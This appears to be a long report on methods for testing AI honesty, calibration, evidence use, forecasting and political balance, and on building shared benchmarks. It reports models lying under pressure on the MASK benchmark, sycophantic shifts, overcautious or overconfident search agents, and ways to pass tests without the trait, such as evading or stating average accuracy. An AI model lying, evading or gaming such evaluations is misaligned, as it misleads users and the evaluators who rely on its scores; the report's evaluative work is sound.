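A model can pass a calibration test by stating the same probability every time, as the second model does with its 70%. Anyone who knows a model's average accuracy on a benchmark could train it to state that number. A model that gave 95% for its seven right answers and 20% for its three wrong ones would have a Brier score of about 0.014. The Brier score therefore rewards a model for distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, but a tester who reports only calibration will not see whether it can.

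Calibration testing needs a reference answer for every question and a rule for getting a probability from the model, since most answers don't come with one. Şenol and colleagues ask the model for this probability in a separate turn, on a scale from 0 to 100. They score it only on questions where the model gave an unhedged answer, to avoid counting declining twice. Across their 14 models, calibration did not reliably correlate with restraint, though the relationship remains quite uncertain with so few models.

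### Honesty under pressure

Older tests of "honesty" mostly did not measure whether models were willing to lie. TruthfulQA, from 2022, tested whether models would repeat plausible-sounding misinformation. At first, larger models did worse because they had picked up more popular misconceptions. Even larger models later did better, and developers tended to present such gains as gains in honesty. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) object that these gains may reflect only greater knowledge, since a model that knows more can score higher while remaining just as willing to lie.

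Their own benchmark, MASK, compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when nothing is at stake. Each example concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The procedure has three steps:

1. The tester asks about the proposition neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no propositions, the tester also asks two related questions. If the answers disagree, the model counts as having no belief.
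2. The tester gives the model a reason to say something false. It might have to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood, defend its own earlier error, or serve an employer who wants users to hear a false story.
3. Another language model works out what each reply asserts about the proposition, and a program compares them. A mismatch between the pressured statement and the belief is a lie.

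The comparison doesn't use the true poverty rate, so a model that believed the rate was 3%, and kept saying so under pressure, would count as honest but inaccurate. The test does, however, cover only verifiable facts and leaves out subjective or widely debated questions. It also counts only explicit falsehoods, so Mary, who answered her boyfriend with a true but misleading remark about mononucleosis, would pass.

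The designers published 1,000 examples and hold back another 500 to detect models that have merely learned the public ones. In the original 2025 results, Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to be less honest.

Later scores are much higher. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the private examples, lists honesty scores of about 96% for the top two models and 95% for Claude Sonnet 4 (with reasoning switched on), compared with 60% for a GPT-4o version from November 2024. SpaceXAI's 2026 figures for Grok imply scores of 98% to 99% on its modified version of the benchmark. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives its own model only about 45%. But the top scores leave little room to tell the best models apart, and *Smarter Models Lie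 Less* describes the benchmark as getting saturated. Some of the improvement may come from the prompts, because their writers were trying to catch specific older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A more basic problem is that the score equals 100% minus the share of lies, so evasive replies and inconsistent beliefs count in a model's favour. These two categories make up roughly 25% to 35% of replies, according to Scale Labs. A model that is honest on 30 examples out of 100, evades 60 and lies on 10 scores 90%, while one that is honest on 85 and lies on 15 scores 85%. If the tester counts only the examples where a model was honest or lied, the first model scores 75% and the second still scores 85%.

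*Smarter Models Lie Less* asks why the leaderboard doesn't use the share of honest replies instead. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *The MASK Benchmark*, a commenter proposes leaving out evasions because they aren't obviously honest or dishonest. Someone from the benchmark's side replies that the paper's appendix has an alternative score, which drops the examples without a belief but keeps evasions in the total. Publishing the shares of honest, dishonest and evasive replies seems better than any of these scores, because a single honesty score can't distinguish a model that dodges questions from one that answers them truthfully.

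### Use of evidence in search agents

MASK covers what a model says, but not how it looks things up. A search agent is a model that alternates between reasoning, searching and reading until it gives an answer. Testers usually grade only the final answer, so they miss how the agent handled what it read.

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, built SeekBench to grade the steps in between. Three experts labelled 190 agent transcripts, with over 1,800 steps, to develop and check the labelling scheme. A language model then applied the scheme to 28,493 transcripts. The labels support three scores:

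- groundedness, the share of reasoning steps that the retrieved evidence supports;
- recovery, or how quickly the agent gets from poor search results to good ones;
- calibration, which here means answering when the evidence is good and holding back when it isn't. It has nothing to do with stated probabilities.

The researchers give each batch of search results one point for being clear and one for being sufficient to answer the question. A batch with both points counts as good evidence. An agent is overconfident if it answers without ever finding good evidence, and overcautious if it finds good evidence but still doesn't answer.

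All the agents were built on, or compared with, a small model called Qwen-2.5-7B. Some had gone through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, in this case mainly for correct answers. The training made the answers more accurate but did not improve the reasoning behind them. The model without this training, given a few worked examples in its prompt, had the highest groundedness score, 0.27, which means that it could support only about a quarter of its reasoning steps with what it had found.

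The agents were much better at summarising evidence than at planning the next search, where all of them scored below 0.2. Training made them somewhat more cautious, with the rate of overconfident answers falling from 63.1% to 35.3% and the rate of overcautious ones rising from 3.0% to 8.5%. When the untrained model wrote answers from evidence that other agents had gathered, it gained more than any trained agent did, so part of the apparent improvement in reasoning probably came from better searching.

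These models are small by late-2026 standards, and the groundedness result may not carry over to the leading ones. A safer methodological conclusion is that an accuracy benchmark would have ranked most of the trained agents as simply better, even though they had improved in one respect and fallen behind in another.

SeekBench needs some ground truth, though less than an accuracy test. A grader must decide whether a document supports a step and whether the evidence is sufficient, and the recovery score also counts a correct final answer as success. The researchers also removed questions whose reference answers rewarded speculation. For example, an agent could answer "John von Neumann" to the question "Who developed the CPU?" and get full credit, although the sources it found named no single developer.

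An agent can score well on groundedness by reading only sources that agree with it and summarising them faithfully. Each step would have support, but the conclusion could still be badly one-sided. To catch this, the tester must know what else the agent could have found.

### Claim-by-claim precision

An answer can also be well supported overall but careless in its details. To address this, Forethought sketches a "pedantic mode", in which a system avoids even ambiguously false or misleading statements, and a benchmark to test it. A program would list every claim a careful reader could reasonably attribute to the answer and check each against sources. Answers would score higher for accurate, unambiguous wording and lower for any statement that someone could read as false.

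A careful reader might extract three claims from the sentence "Most patients recovered after taking the drug": that most patients recovered, that they had taken the drug, and that the drug helped. If the trial's report confirms the first two but shows that patients on a placebo recovered just as often, only two of the three claims are supported, and the sentence scores 67% even though it is literally true. This is one of the few measures that could catch Mary, because it scores what a reader would take from her words.

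It also requires the most extensive ground truth of any of the measures. The tester needs a source for every claim, including the implied ones, and must decide what counts as a reasonable reading. Two testers might well disagree about whether "after taking the drug" implies that the drug worked. For disputed subjects, Forethought suggests that a related tool, which rates public figures on their past statements, could either let users name the sources they trust or mark the claim as controversial. Either approach could work here, although the first would give different users different scores for the same answer.

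A model could score well on precision by saying very little. "Researchers have studied this drug" is hard to fault but doesn't help a patient. A model could also add safe, trivial claims to dilute a false one. Forethought lists separate measures for clarity, which would penalise hedging that hides what a model is committing to, and for thoroughness, which would reward suitable coverage. A precision score probably shouldn't be reported without them. The benchmark is still a proposal, and Forethought suggests starting with a few subject areas.

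### Consistency across wordings and days

In a consistency test, the tester asks a model one question in several wordings, or on several days, and counts how often the answers agree. The test needs no answer key. If a model says that an action was wrong and then that it was acceptable, at least one of the answers misrepresents its view, whether or not the action was wrong.

Huang and Zhang ask models both "was the action wrong?" and "was the action acceptable?" A consistent model says yes to exactly one of these, so its two rates of saying yes should add up to 100%. If it says yes 70% of the time to one and 50% to the other, the extra 20 points reflect a preference for the word "yes", not a moral judgement. They found that pressure from a user shifts models towards "no". A tester who asked only one question could easily mistake that shift for a change of moral judgement.

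Wording affects the other measures too. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* notes that sycophancy benchmarks each fix the number of turns, the content of the objection and whether the user names an answer, without testing how much these choices matter. It cites earlier work showing that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user's message is phrased as a question rather than an assertion.

A question has to be repeated many times to show much about how consistently a model answers it. Huang and Zhang asked for each moral verdict 21 times, and note that 21 identical answers are still compatible with a model giving the opposite verdict up to 13% of the time (0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05). Repeating a test on later days can detect changes to a hosted model or its system prompt, which a developer can make without changing the product's name. These repeated tests should ask about settled facts, since answers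 about current events ought to change when the events do.

*Martingale Score* (He and Shirado, 2025) applies a related idea to changes of mind. A reasoner that follows the rules of probability shouldn't be able to predict the direction of its own next revision. If it expects to end up at 80%, it should be at 80% already. The tester records a model's probability before and after it reasons about each of many questions, then checks whether the starting figure predicts the change. If high estimates tend to rise and low ones to fall, reasoning is reinforcing the model's initial view. This test needs no ground truth either, and where correct answers were available, the score predicted accuracy.

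Consistency tests are perhaps the easiest of these tests to pass without seeking the truth. A model that dates the fall of Constantinople to 1435 instead of 1453, however and whenever it is asked, gets a perfect score for consistency. A model that never revises its estimates gets a perfect result from He and Shirado's method, because there are no changes to predict.

### Forecasting

Forecasting questions have a correct answer that nobody knows when the model responds, so the model can't have memorised it and the tester can't have picked it to suit a side. Someone still has to write a clear rule for settling the question, but they do so before the outcome is known, when the rule is harder to skew towards one side.

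Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular contests between AI systems and its professional forecasters. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots forecast 297 questions in the spring 2026 round, including how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from 1.25 points in spring 2026 and about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The summer gap had a p-value of 0.935, which means that a gap at least this large would occur about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. People still did better individually, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the previous round.

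A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so it matters a lot which bots a headline refers to. A bot's score also reflects the whole system, not just the model, because its builder decides how it searches for news and combines several forecasts.

Another benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, had concluded that AI had probably caught up (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

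Some of that benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. The forecaster receives the current market price with each of these questions and can copy it without doing any research or using judgement. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that 442 of the forecasters tested by August 2026 had done worse than the price they were given, and that none had reliably beaten it. A tester could withhold the price, or give credit only for improving on it.

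Forecasting tests are also slow. The spring questions took up to five months to resolve, and by then a developer may have replaced the model. The tests cover only questions that future events will settle, which leaves out most of history and nearly all of ethics.

### How much ground truth each measure needs

A body that wanted to avoid judging whether any answer is correct could use only the measures at the top of this table. It would then have trouble catching a model that approves everything or repeats the same mistake, because checking for those shortcuts requires at least a few questions with known answers.

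| Measure | Ground truth needed | A way to pass without the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency across wordings and days | None | Give the same wrong answer every time |
| Predictability of changes of mind | None | Never revise an estimate |
| Flip test for sycophancy or developer bias | None for the skew; an answer key to tell good switches from bad ones after pushback | Approve everything, or excuse every company |
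| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | None for the comparison, but the questions must concern checkable facts | Evade, or hold no stable belief |
| Use of evidence (SeekBench) | The retrieved documents, a judgement of whether they suffice, and some reference answers | Read only agreeable sources and summarise them faithfully |
| Forecasting | One outcome per question, which arrives later | Copy the market price |
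| Calibration (Brier score) | One reference answer per question, available at once | State the average accuracy every time |
| Claim-by-claim precision ("pedantic mode") | A source for every claim, including implied ones | Say very little |

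## Judging conduct without ruling on contested answers

Since only an answer key can expose a model that keeps repeating the same mistake, the case for a neutral testing body depends on how much it can score without taking a position on anything people dispute. The argument has four steps:

1. People who disagree about an answer can still agree on the marks of good inquiry, such as applying one standard of evidence to both sides.
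2. A tester can score those marks without knowing the disputed answer.
3. If the tester publishes the questions, the scoring rules and the raw outputs, critics can check the scoring.
4. An outside body can therefore vouch for a method without deciding what is true.

Politics puts the most strain on this argument, and researchers, journalists and developers have run several large tests of political balance since 2025.

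### Agreement about fair treatment

Some of the best evidence that opponents can recognise fairness comes from a survey by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford. They collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models, then asked 10,007 Americans to compare the answers in pairs and judge their slant. *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* reports that people, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. If partisans simply called their own side's views fair, Democrats should have seen little slant. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people noticed the difference.

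The topics were mostly trade-offs between values, which facts alone can't settle. People may find it harder to agree on fair treatment when each side thinks the other has the facts wrong.

They also agree less when they have to apply a detailed rule. Anthropic's political test asks a model for help with the same topic from two opposing perspectives, and another model grades whether the two replies are equally helpful. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time when grading, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time.

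Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes some of the disagreements between two graders, GPT-5 and Claude. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply said only that the issue was complex and that people differed, without doing what the user had asked. Claude marked such pairs as failures. Both graders had the same instructions, so "treat both sides alike" did not settle whether a polite non-answer counts as equal treatment. A testing body would have to decide that, but could do so without taking a view on abortion or taxes.

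### Where equal treatment misleads

Under Anthropic's grading rule, both replies should show similar depth of analysis, engagement and strength of evidence. This works reasonably well for minimum wages, where economists disagree about the effect on employment. A model that cites careful studies for one side and anecdotes for the other is probably slanted.

The same rule would give the wrong result for evolution and intelligent design. It would penalize an accurate model for offering far more evidence for evolution, and reward a model that padded the case for intelligent design or left out most of the evidence for evolution. The tester could drop the topic or score it against a reference answer, but either choice means ruling that the matter is settled.

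How loudly people argue about a question is a poor guide to whether it is open. Evans and colleagues distinguish questions on which the evidence is ambiguous from questions on which powerful interests want a particular conclusion. Powerful interests want particular conclusions about both minimum wages and evolution, but the evidence is ambiguous only on minimum wages. If a body marked a question "contested" whenever it received enough complaints, organised groups could reopen settled questions.

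Written scoring rules often leave the grader to decide which viewpoints are legitimate and whether a consensus exists. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) penalises one-sided coverage where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Unless the rules list the topics that qualify, the grading model will usually decide.

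A tester could use a published rule instead. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, keeps a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. Anyone can check this against polls, and the result doesn't depend on the tester's own opinions. But because the rule considers only voters' opinions, it would treat a factual question as open whenever the parties' voters split on it, even if nearly every researcher agreed on the answer.

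Evans and colleagues would call a question settled if the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly find it uncontroversial. This definition would count evolution as settled, although someone must still decide who has investigated thoroughly, and it helps little with questions of value. A sensible body would probably use expert surveys for facts and opinion polls for values, and say which it used for each question.

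Many political questions mix the two. The LessWrong essay gives tariffs as an example, since there is ample evidence that they tend to do harm, and most Republicans used to cite that evidence. If a scoring rule now counts scepticism about tariffs as left-leaning, a model's bias score can rise even if its answers stay the same.

The wording of a question can also favour one side. One survey question was whether the government should decide what classes colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail?" Few conservatives would agree that they oppose academic freedom. Another was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources, with "yes" as the right-leaning answer, though most Republicans would probably say no.

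Some false beliefs are so popular that nobody contests them. Joe Collman, whose critique of *Truthful AI* came up earlier, calls these "cherished illusions" and doubts that any standards body would face a public outcry to defend a model that contradicted one. Such a belief would look settled in polls, and might in expert surveys too. Evans and colleagues suggest marking many judgements as provisional, re-examining them continually and letting developers submit evidence. This would help where there is good evidence against the belief and somebody is willing to present it.

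### Caveats and settled sub-questions

On open questions, Evans and colleagues would penalise overconfident answers on either side and allow tentative ones. For example, a model would fail if it stated flatly that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment. It could say that minimum wage laws don't seem to reduce employment much in most places, provided it added that many people read the evidence differently.

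The evaluators can then score the settled questions that bear on the open one. They may not know what a minimum wage does to employment, but they can check whether a model correctly reports what economists said in a survey, or summarises the main arguments accurately. Evans and colleagues liken a system that makes only such statements to a knowledgeable journalist whom anyone could question. The system could still cherry-pick, though they hope follow-up questions would reduce this. A benchmark could test for cherry-picking directly by listing the most relevant findings in advance and counting how many from each side appear in the answer.

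They also see two risks in allowing caveated claims. Models might caveat every statement, although this would irritate users and give developers a reason to stop it. A skilled deceiver might also mislead people while sounding unsure, so the standard might have to require a system to state the consensus whenever it disagrees.

Collman's rejoinder, which the example of the cleaning products illustrated, is that a capable system's doubt is itself evidence to the listener. The effect can be large. Suppose a user is 90% sure that humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor, and asks a system that she knows to be well informed. From experience, she expects it to say "experts disagree" about 5% of well-supported claims and 60% of poorly supported ones. It says "experts disagree". By Bayes' rule, her confidence should fall to

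(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 43%.

The figures are invented, but they show how a single hedge can do more damage than many outright falsehoods, because she might have spotted the falsehoods. Collman adds that if a system is right 80% of the time when it claims "very low confidence", listeners will learn to take that phrase to mean 80%. Some people may also use software that removes caveats before they read the answer.

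Testers can answer part of this objection by checking doubt the same way they check confidence. They can ask about many settled matters and count how often the model hedges. A model that answers "experts disagree" as readily about evolution as about minimum wages should score badly. Collman's objection still seems to hold for minimum wages, because testers can compare the model's account of the disagreement with surveys of economists but cannot show that the model is more doubtful than the evidence warrants.

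### Tests of political balance

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put the questions from Westwood's survey to six companies' models for the Washington Post in June 2026. The models had to answer in 30 words or fewer, at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and only right-leaning ones once. DeepSeek's model was close behind. Google's Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in 57% of cases and only the left-leaning side in 43%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave left-only answers more often. Even Arya, which the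 right-wing site Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, so each question counts for more than three percentage points.

Gemini was also the only model to offer an argument for conquering territory. The Post's scoring counts this as balance, though many people on both sides would call it a fault.

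*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from Sweden. Before the September 2026 election, the team, led from Chalmers University of Technology, gave six models writing tasks such as essays, speeches and social media captions. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 tasks and three framings (neutral, for and against), for 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in all. Most of the proposals came from online quizzes that match Swedish voters with parties. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the replies into five grades, from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate category for refusals. The researchers have prepared 540 replies for human coders to check, but the check is unfinished.

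With neutral framing, at least half of GPT's texts were balanced or ambivalent on 77 of the 107 issues. The figure was 43 for Gemini, 31 for Claude and 9 for Grok. On 50 issues, at least half of Grok's texts argued only for the proposal.

The neutral framing may favour yes, since the paper's example asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. No model had a majority of opposing texts on any of the 107 issues, so some of the support is probably compliance with the prompt. But compliance doesn't explain Grok's politics. Grok leaned against a third legal gender (−0.46 on a scale from −2 to +2, where the other models averaged +0.83) and strongly for repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+1.92 against +0.79), whereas a model that simply complied would have supported both. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which gave seven chatbots political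 quizzes, also found that only Grok shifted notably with politics in Washington.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the study found no clear preference for any party. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant.

Another reason not to read much into the party distances is that they depend partly on how strongly each party answers. The researchers code each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, and average the gap between the party's position and the model's. A perfectly balanced model scores 0 on every issue, so its distance from a party is the average strength of that party's positions. A party that mostly "agrees" or "disagrees" will look closer to it than one that does so "completely", whatever the parties' views. GPT,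 the most neutral model, was equally close to the Social Democrats and the Center Party (1.52 each), which may reflect how firmly those parties answered the quizzes more than GPT's own leanings.

### The developers' own methods

Anthropic published its method in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. It measures how often a model treats the two sides alike, how often it acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

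Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic says system prompts can noticeably change the result, so this may partly explain GPT-5's lower score. The test measures whether a model is equally willing to help each side when asked, so a model could score perfectly and still lean left whenever someone asks an open question.

OpenAI's test, from October 2025, has about 500 prompts. It covers 100 topics, each with five questions that run from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults:

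- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- stating political opinions as its own;
- covering one side only;
- refusing without good reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI says the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. Charged liberal prompts biased the models' answers more than charged conservative ones did.

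OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is hard to interpret because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

### Why the results differ

The Post found that OpenAI's model usually gave one side, while the Chalmers team found that GPT was usually balanced. The LessWrong essay explains much of the gap. Its author repeated the Post's test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removing the restrictions one at a time.

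| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| The Post's prompt, repeated | Similar | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions also removed | 15.8% | 0% |

For GPT-5.5, the total drop is about 64 percentage points. Removing the word limit accounted for around 18 points, removing the rest of the system prompt for 28, and removing the fringe questions for 18. A different order of removal might have produced a different split. In the final version, GPT-5.5 presented both sides 81.1% of the time. This is not far from the Chalmers result of mostly balanced texts on 72% of issues, though the two figures measure different things.

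**Task.** The Post's 30-word limit left little room for a second side, whereas the Chalmers team allowed 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. The Post's prompt also told the models not to give "the essay" a title, and the LessWrong author suspects that the word "essay" encouraged them to argue for one side. The evidence for this is weak, since the differences were within the margin of error. GPT also stayed mostly balanced in the Chalmers test, even though that test asked for many essays.

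A country's political centre affects which party a text seems to favour. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a similar US study in which every model leaned towards the Democrats, and note that Sweden is generally further left than the US on taxes and welfare. Single-payer health care, for example, is a left-wing position in the US but much less distinctively so in Europe. This helps explain the party comparisons, but not why GPT presented both sides in its Swedish texts and only one in its short American answers.

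The Chalmers team used a version of OpenAI's chat model labelled May 2026, which may have differed from the Post's. That could have contributed to the gap, but the LessWrong replication produced most of the gap with one model, so a version difference isn't needed to explain that much of it.

The Post scored any answer that included a position from each side as "both". The Chalmers scheme was stricter and counted a text that overwhelmingly favoured one side with a caveat as "mostly pro" or "mostly con". Applying the Post's rule in the Swedish study would therefore have made GPT look even more balanced and widened the gap between the two studies.

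Scoring also matters a great deal. One reader of *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* imagined a model that always mentions both sides and always recommends the left-wing policy. Such a model would pass the Post's rule. The author had other models rescore the answers for any preference between the sides, and 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned at least slightly left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. The percentages are consistent with the rescoring having used the same 95 answers that gave the 15.8% figure. So GPT-5.5 does seem to lean left, mostly by a moderate amount, but the reported figure can be 16%, 73% or 80% depending on the prompt and the scoring rule.

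Averages can also hide a lean. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* compares 31 models with legislators, judges and voters, and finds that a small overall preference often results from extreme views on separate topics that cancel each other out. A Chalmers score near zero could come from balanced texts or from equal numbers of texts for and against.

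### Forced choices and remembered users

Tests on the 2026 US midterm elections differ even more. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and not to hedge. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the researchers had used a developer interface, which it said doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

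A Princeton audit partly supports that objection. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts in the last days before the vote. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers about how to vote. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports that chatbots in Spain also mostly avoided recommending a party, though Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference.

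Both American results can be correct, since Convovo measured which way a model leans when pressed and the Princeton team measured what voters received. The Princeton result seems more relevant to a certificate about conduct, though a company that builds its own product on the developer interface might still want to know Convovo's.

The Princeton team also tested the effect of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Participants asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. With memory on, answers moved towards the participant's own party by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a shift that a test run from a fresh account would miss. The effect is small and the analysis is preliminary. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the sources and tone barely changed. The comparison is close to a flip test for sycophancy, and the researchers could make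 it without deciding which party was right.

### What publication can settle

The dispute over the Post's test shows the value of publishing a method. After the article appeared, OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google said the same of Gemini's few one-sided answers. Because the Post had published its prompt and code, the LessWrong author could run the test and got similar results for both GPT-5.5 and Claude. That supports the Post's account of what GPT-5.5 did under those conditions.

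Publication could not settle whether the test's conditions were fair. Schaul quotes Anthropic's objection that the test does not reflect how most people use its products, and the LessWrong author agrees. Someone who wants short answers, perhaps for a voice assistant, might reasonably find the 30-word version more useful.

The raw answers are at least as valuable as the questions, because critics can apply their own scoring rules to them. When GPT-5.6 Sol applied the Post's rule to the Post's answers, its labels matched the newspaper's in 178 of 180 cases. The rule was clear enough for others to apply, so the disagreement was mainly over whether it was the right rule. Anthropic has released its dataset and grading prompts. OpenAI's post includes only sample prompts and a simplified version of the grader's instructions, so readers can criticise the design but can't repeat the test.

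### How much neutrality is possible

Neutrality about answers is possible to different degrees for different measures.

- **Flip tests, consistency and the predictability of changes of mind.** A body can stay neutral about answers completely, although it still has to choose and word the questions.
- **Political even-handedness.** A body can stay neutral where people disagree about values or where experts are divided. Where the evidence is lopsided, it has to say so, or it will reward false balance.
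- **Calibration, restraint and claim-by-claim precision.** A body can keep to settled questions, which few people will dispute, but it then has to assume that a model behaves similarly on the disputed ones.
- **Forecasting.** A body can stay neutral as long as its rules for resolving the questions are fair.

A certification body probably cannot establish that a model is "politically neutral" in general. Bruinsma and colleagues note that neutrality has competing, sometimes incompatible meanings, and that removing all political judgement is not feasible and may not be desirable. The body could still certify something narrower, for example that a model's replies to two sides were equally detailed on a published list of topics.

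An outside body can vouch for a method without deciding disputed answers, but it still has to decide which questions are disputed. It can do so by a published rule and report the score both with and without the borderline questions. For GPT-5.5 without a system prompt, that would mean reporting both 34.0% and 15.8%, so that readers who draw the line elsewhere can see how much the choice affects the score.

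## Building a shared benchmark and keeping it from being gamed

GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell from about 80% to 16% when the LessWrong author changed the prompt and dropped some questions. Two companies that say they ran the same bias test could report results that far apart even if their models behave alike. A shared benchmark therefore has to standardize much more than its list of questions, including the prompt.

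### What has to be the same

Scores are comparable only if the testers used the same:

- **Questions**, including the same exclusions. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, has 500 tasks, but Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of them and OpenAI has reported results on 477. A model that solves 400 of the 477 scores 83.9%, while on all 500 it could score anything from 80.0% to 84.6%.
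- **Prompts**, including the system prompt and any limit on length.
- **Tools.** A model that can search the web faces a different task from one that has to rely on memory.
- **Number of runs**, and the same way of combining them. Anthropic averaged SWE-bench Verified results over five attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 and 25 for Opus 4.6.
- **Grader.** Even with identical instructions, GPT-5 and Claude sometimes grade the same polite non-answer differently.
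- **Version and date**, for both the model and the benchmark.

Requiring every model to use the same tools and instructions can put a model at a disadvantage, because developers train their models to work with particular ones. A maintainer can run each model twice, once in the standard set-up and once in the developer's own, and publish both results. The second run matters a lot for truth-seeking tests because it is closer to what users get.

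### The benchmarks developers choose

Developers mostly don't report the same benchmarks. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted when they announced new models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks highlighted across 139 releases, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. The most common benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems named AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most common in 16.0%.

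Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but developers presented it as one in only 53.7% of the announcements that used it. In others they called it a test of reasoning, and xAI changed its label for the benchmark from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Few popular benchmarks test truth-seeking. Baack and colleagues class only one of the top fifteen as a test of factuality: SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. None of the fifteen tests sycophancy or political balance. However, the study leaves out model cards, where developers may well report more of their honesty results.

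*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that scores from different releases of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, are not directly comparable. It also found no published score on GPQA Diamond, a widely used science test, for two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2. Outsiders can't tell whether the developers skipped the test or withheld the results. A shared benchmark would have the same problem unless developers agreed in advance to publish their results.

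### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, avoids this problem by running the tests itself. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a public benchmark that outsiders can audit, with the same questions every day and results published in full. The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came out in October 2026 after ten weeks of daily questions. The systems tested were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*.

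For this first phase, Full Fact's staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple factual queries to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The staff scored the answers on five criteria:

- factuality, which covers accurate claims and a fair account of the evidence;
- transparency, which covers admitting uncertainty, citing good sources and separating fact from opinion;
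- timeliness, which includes recognising that information may be out of date;
- consistency across days and wordings;
- civic responsibility, which covers balance on democratically important questions and not amplifying misinformation.

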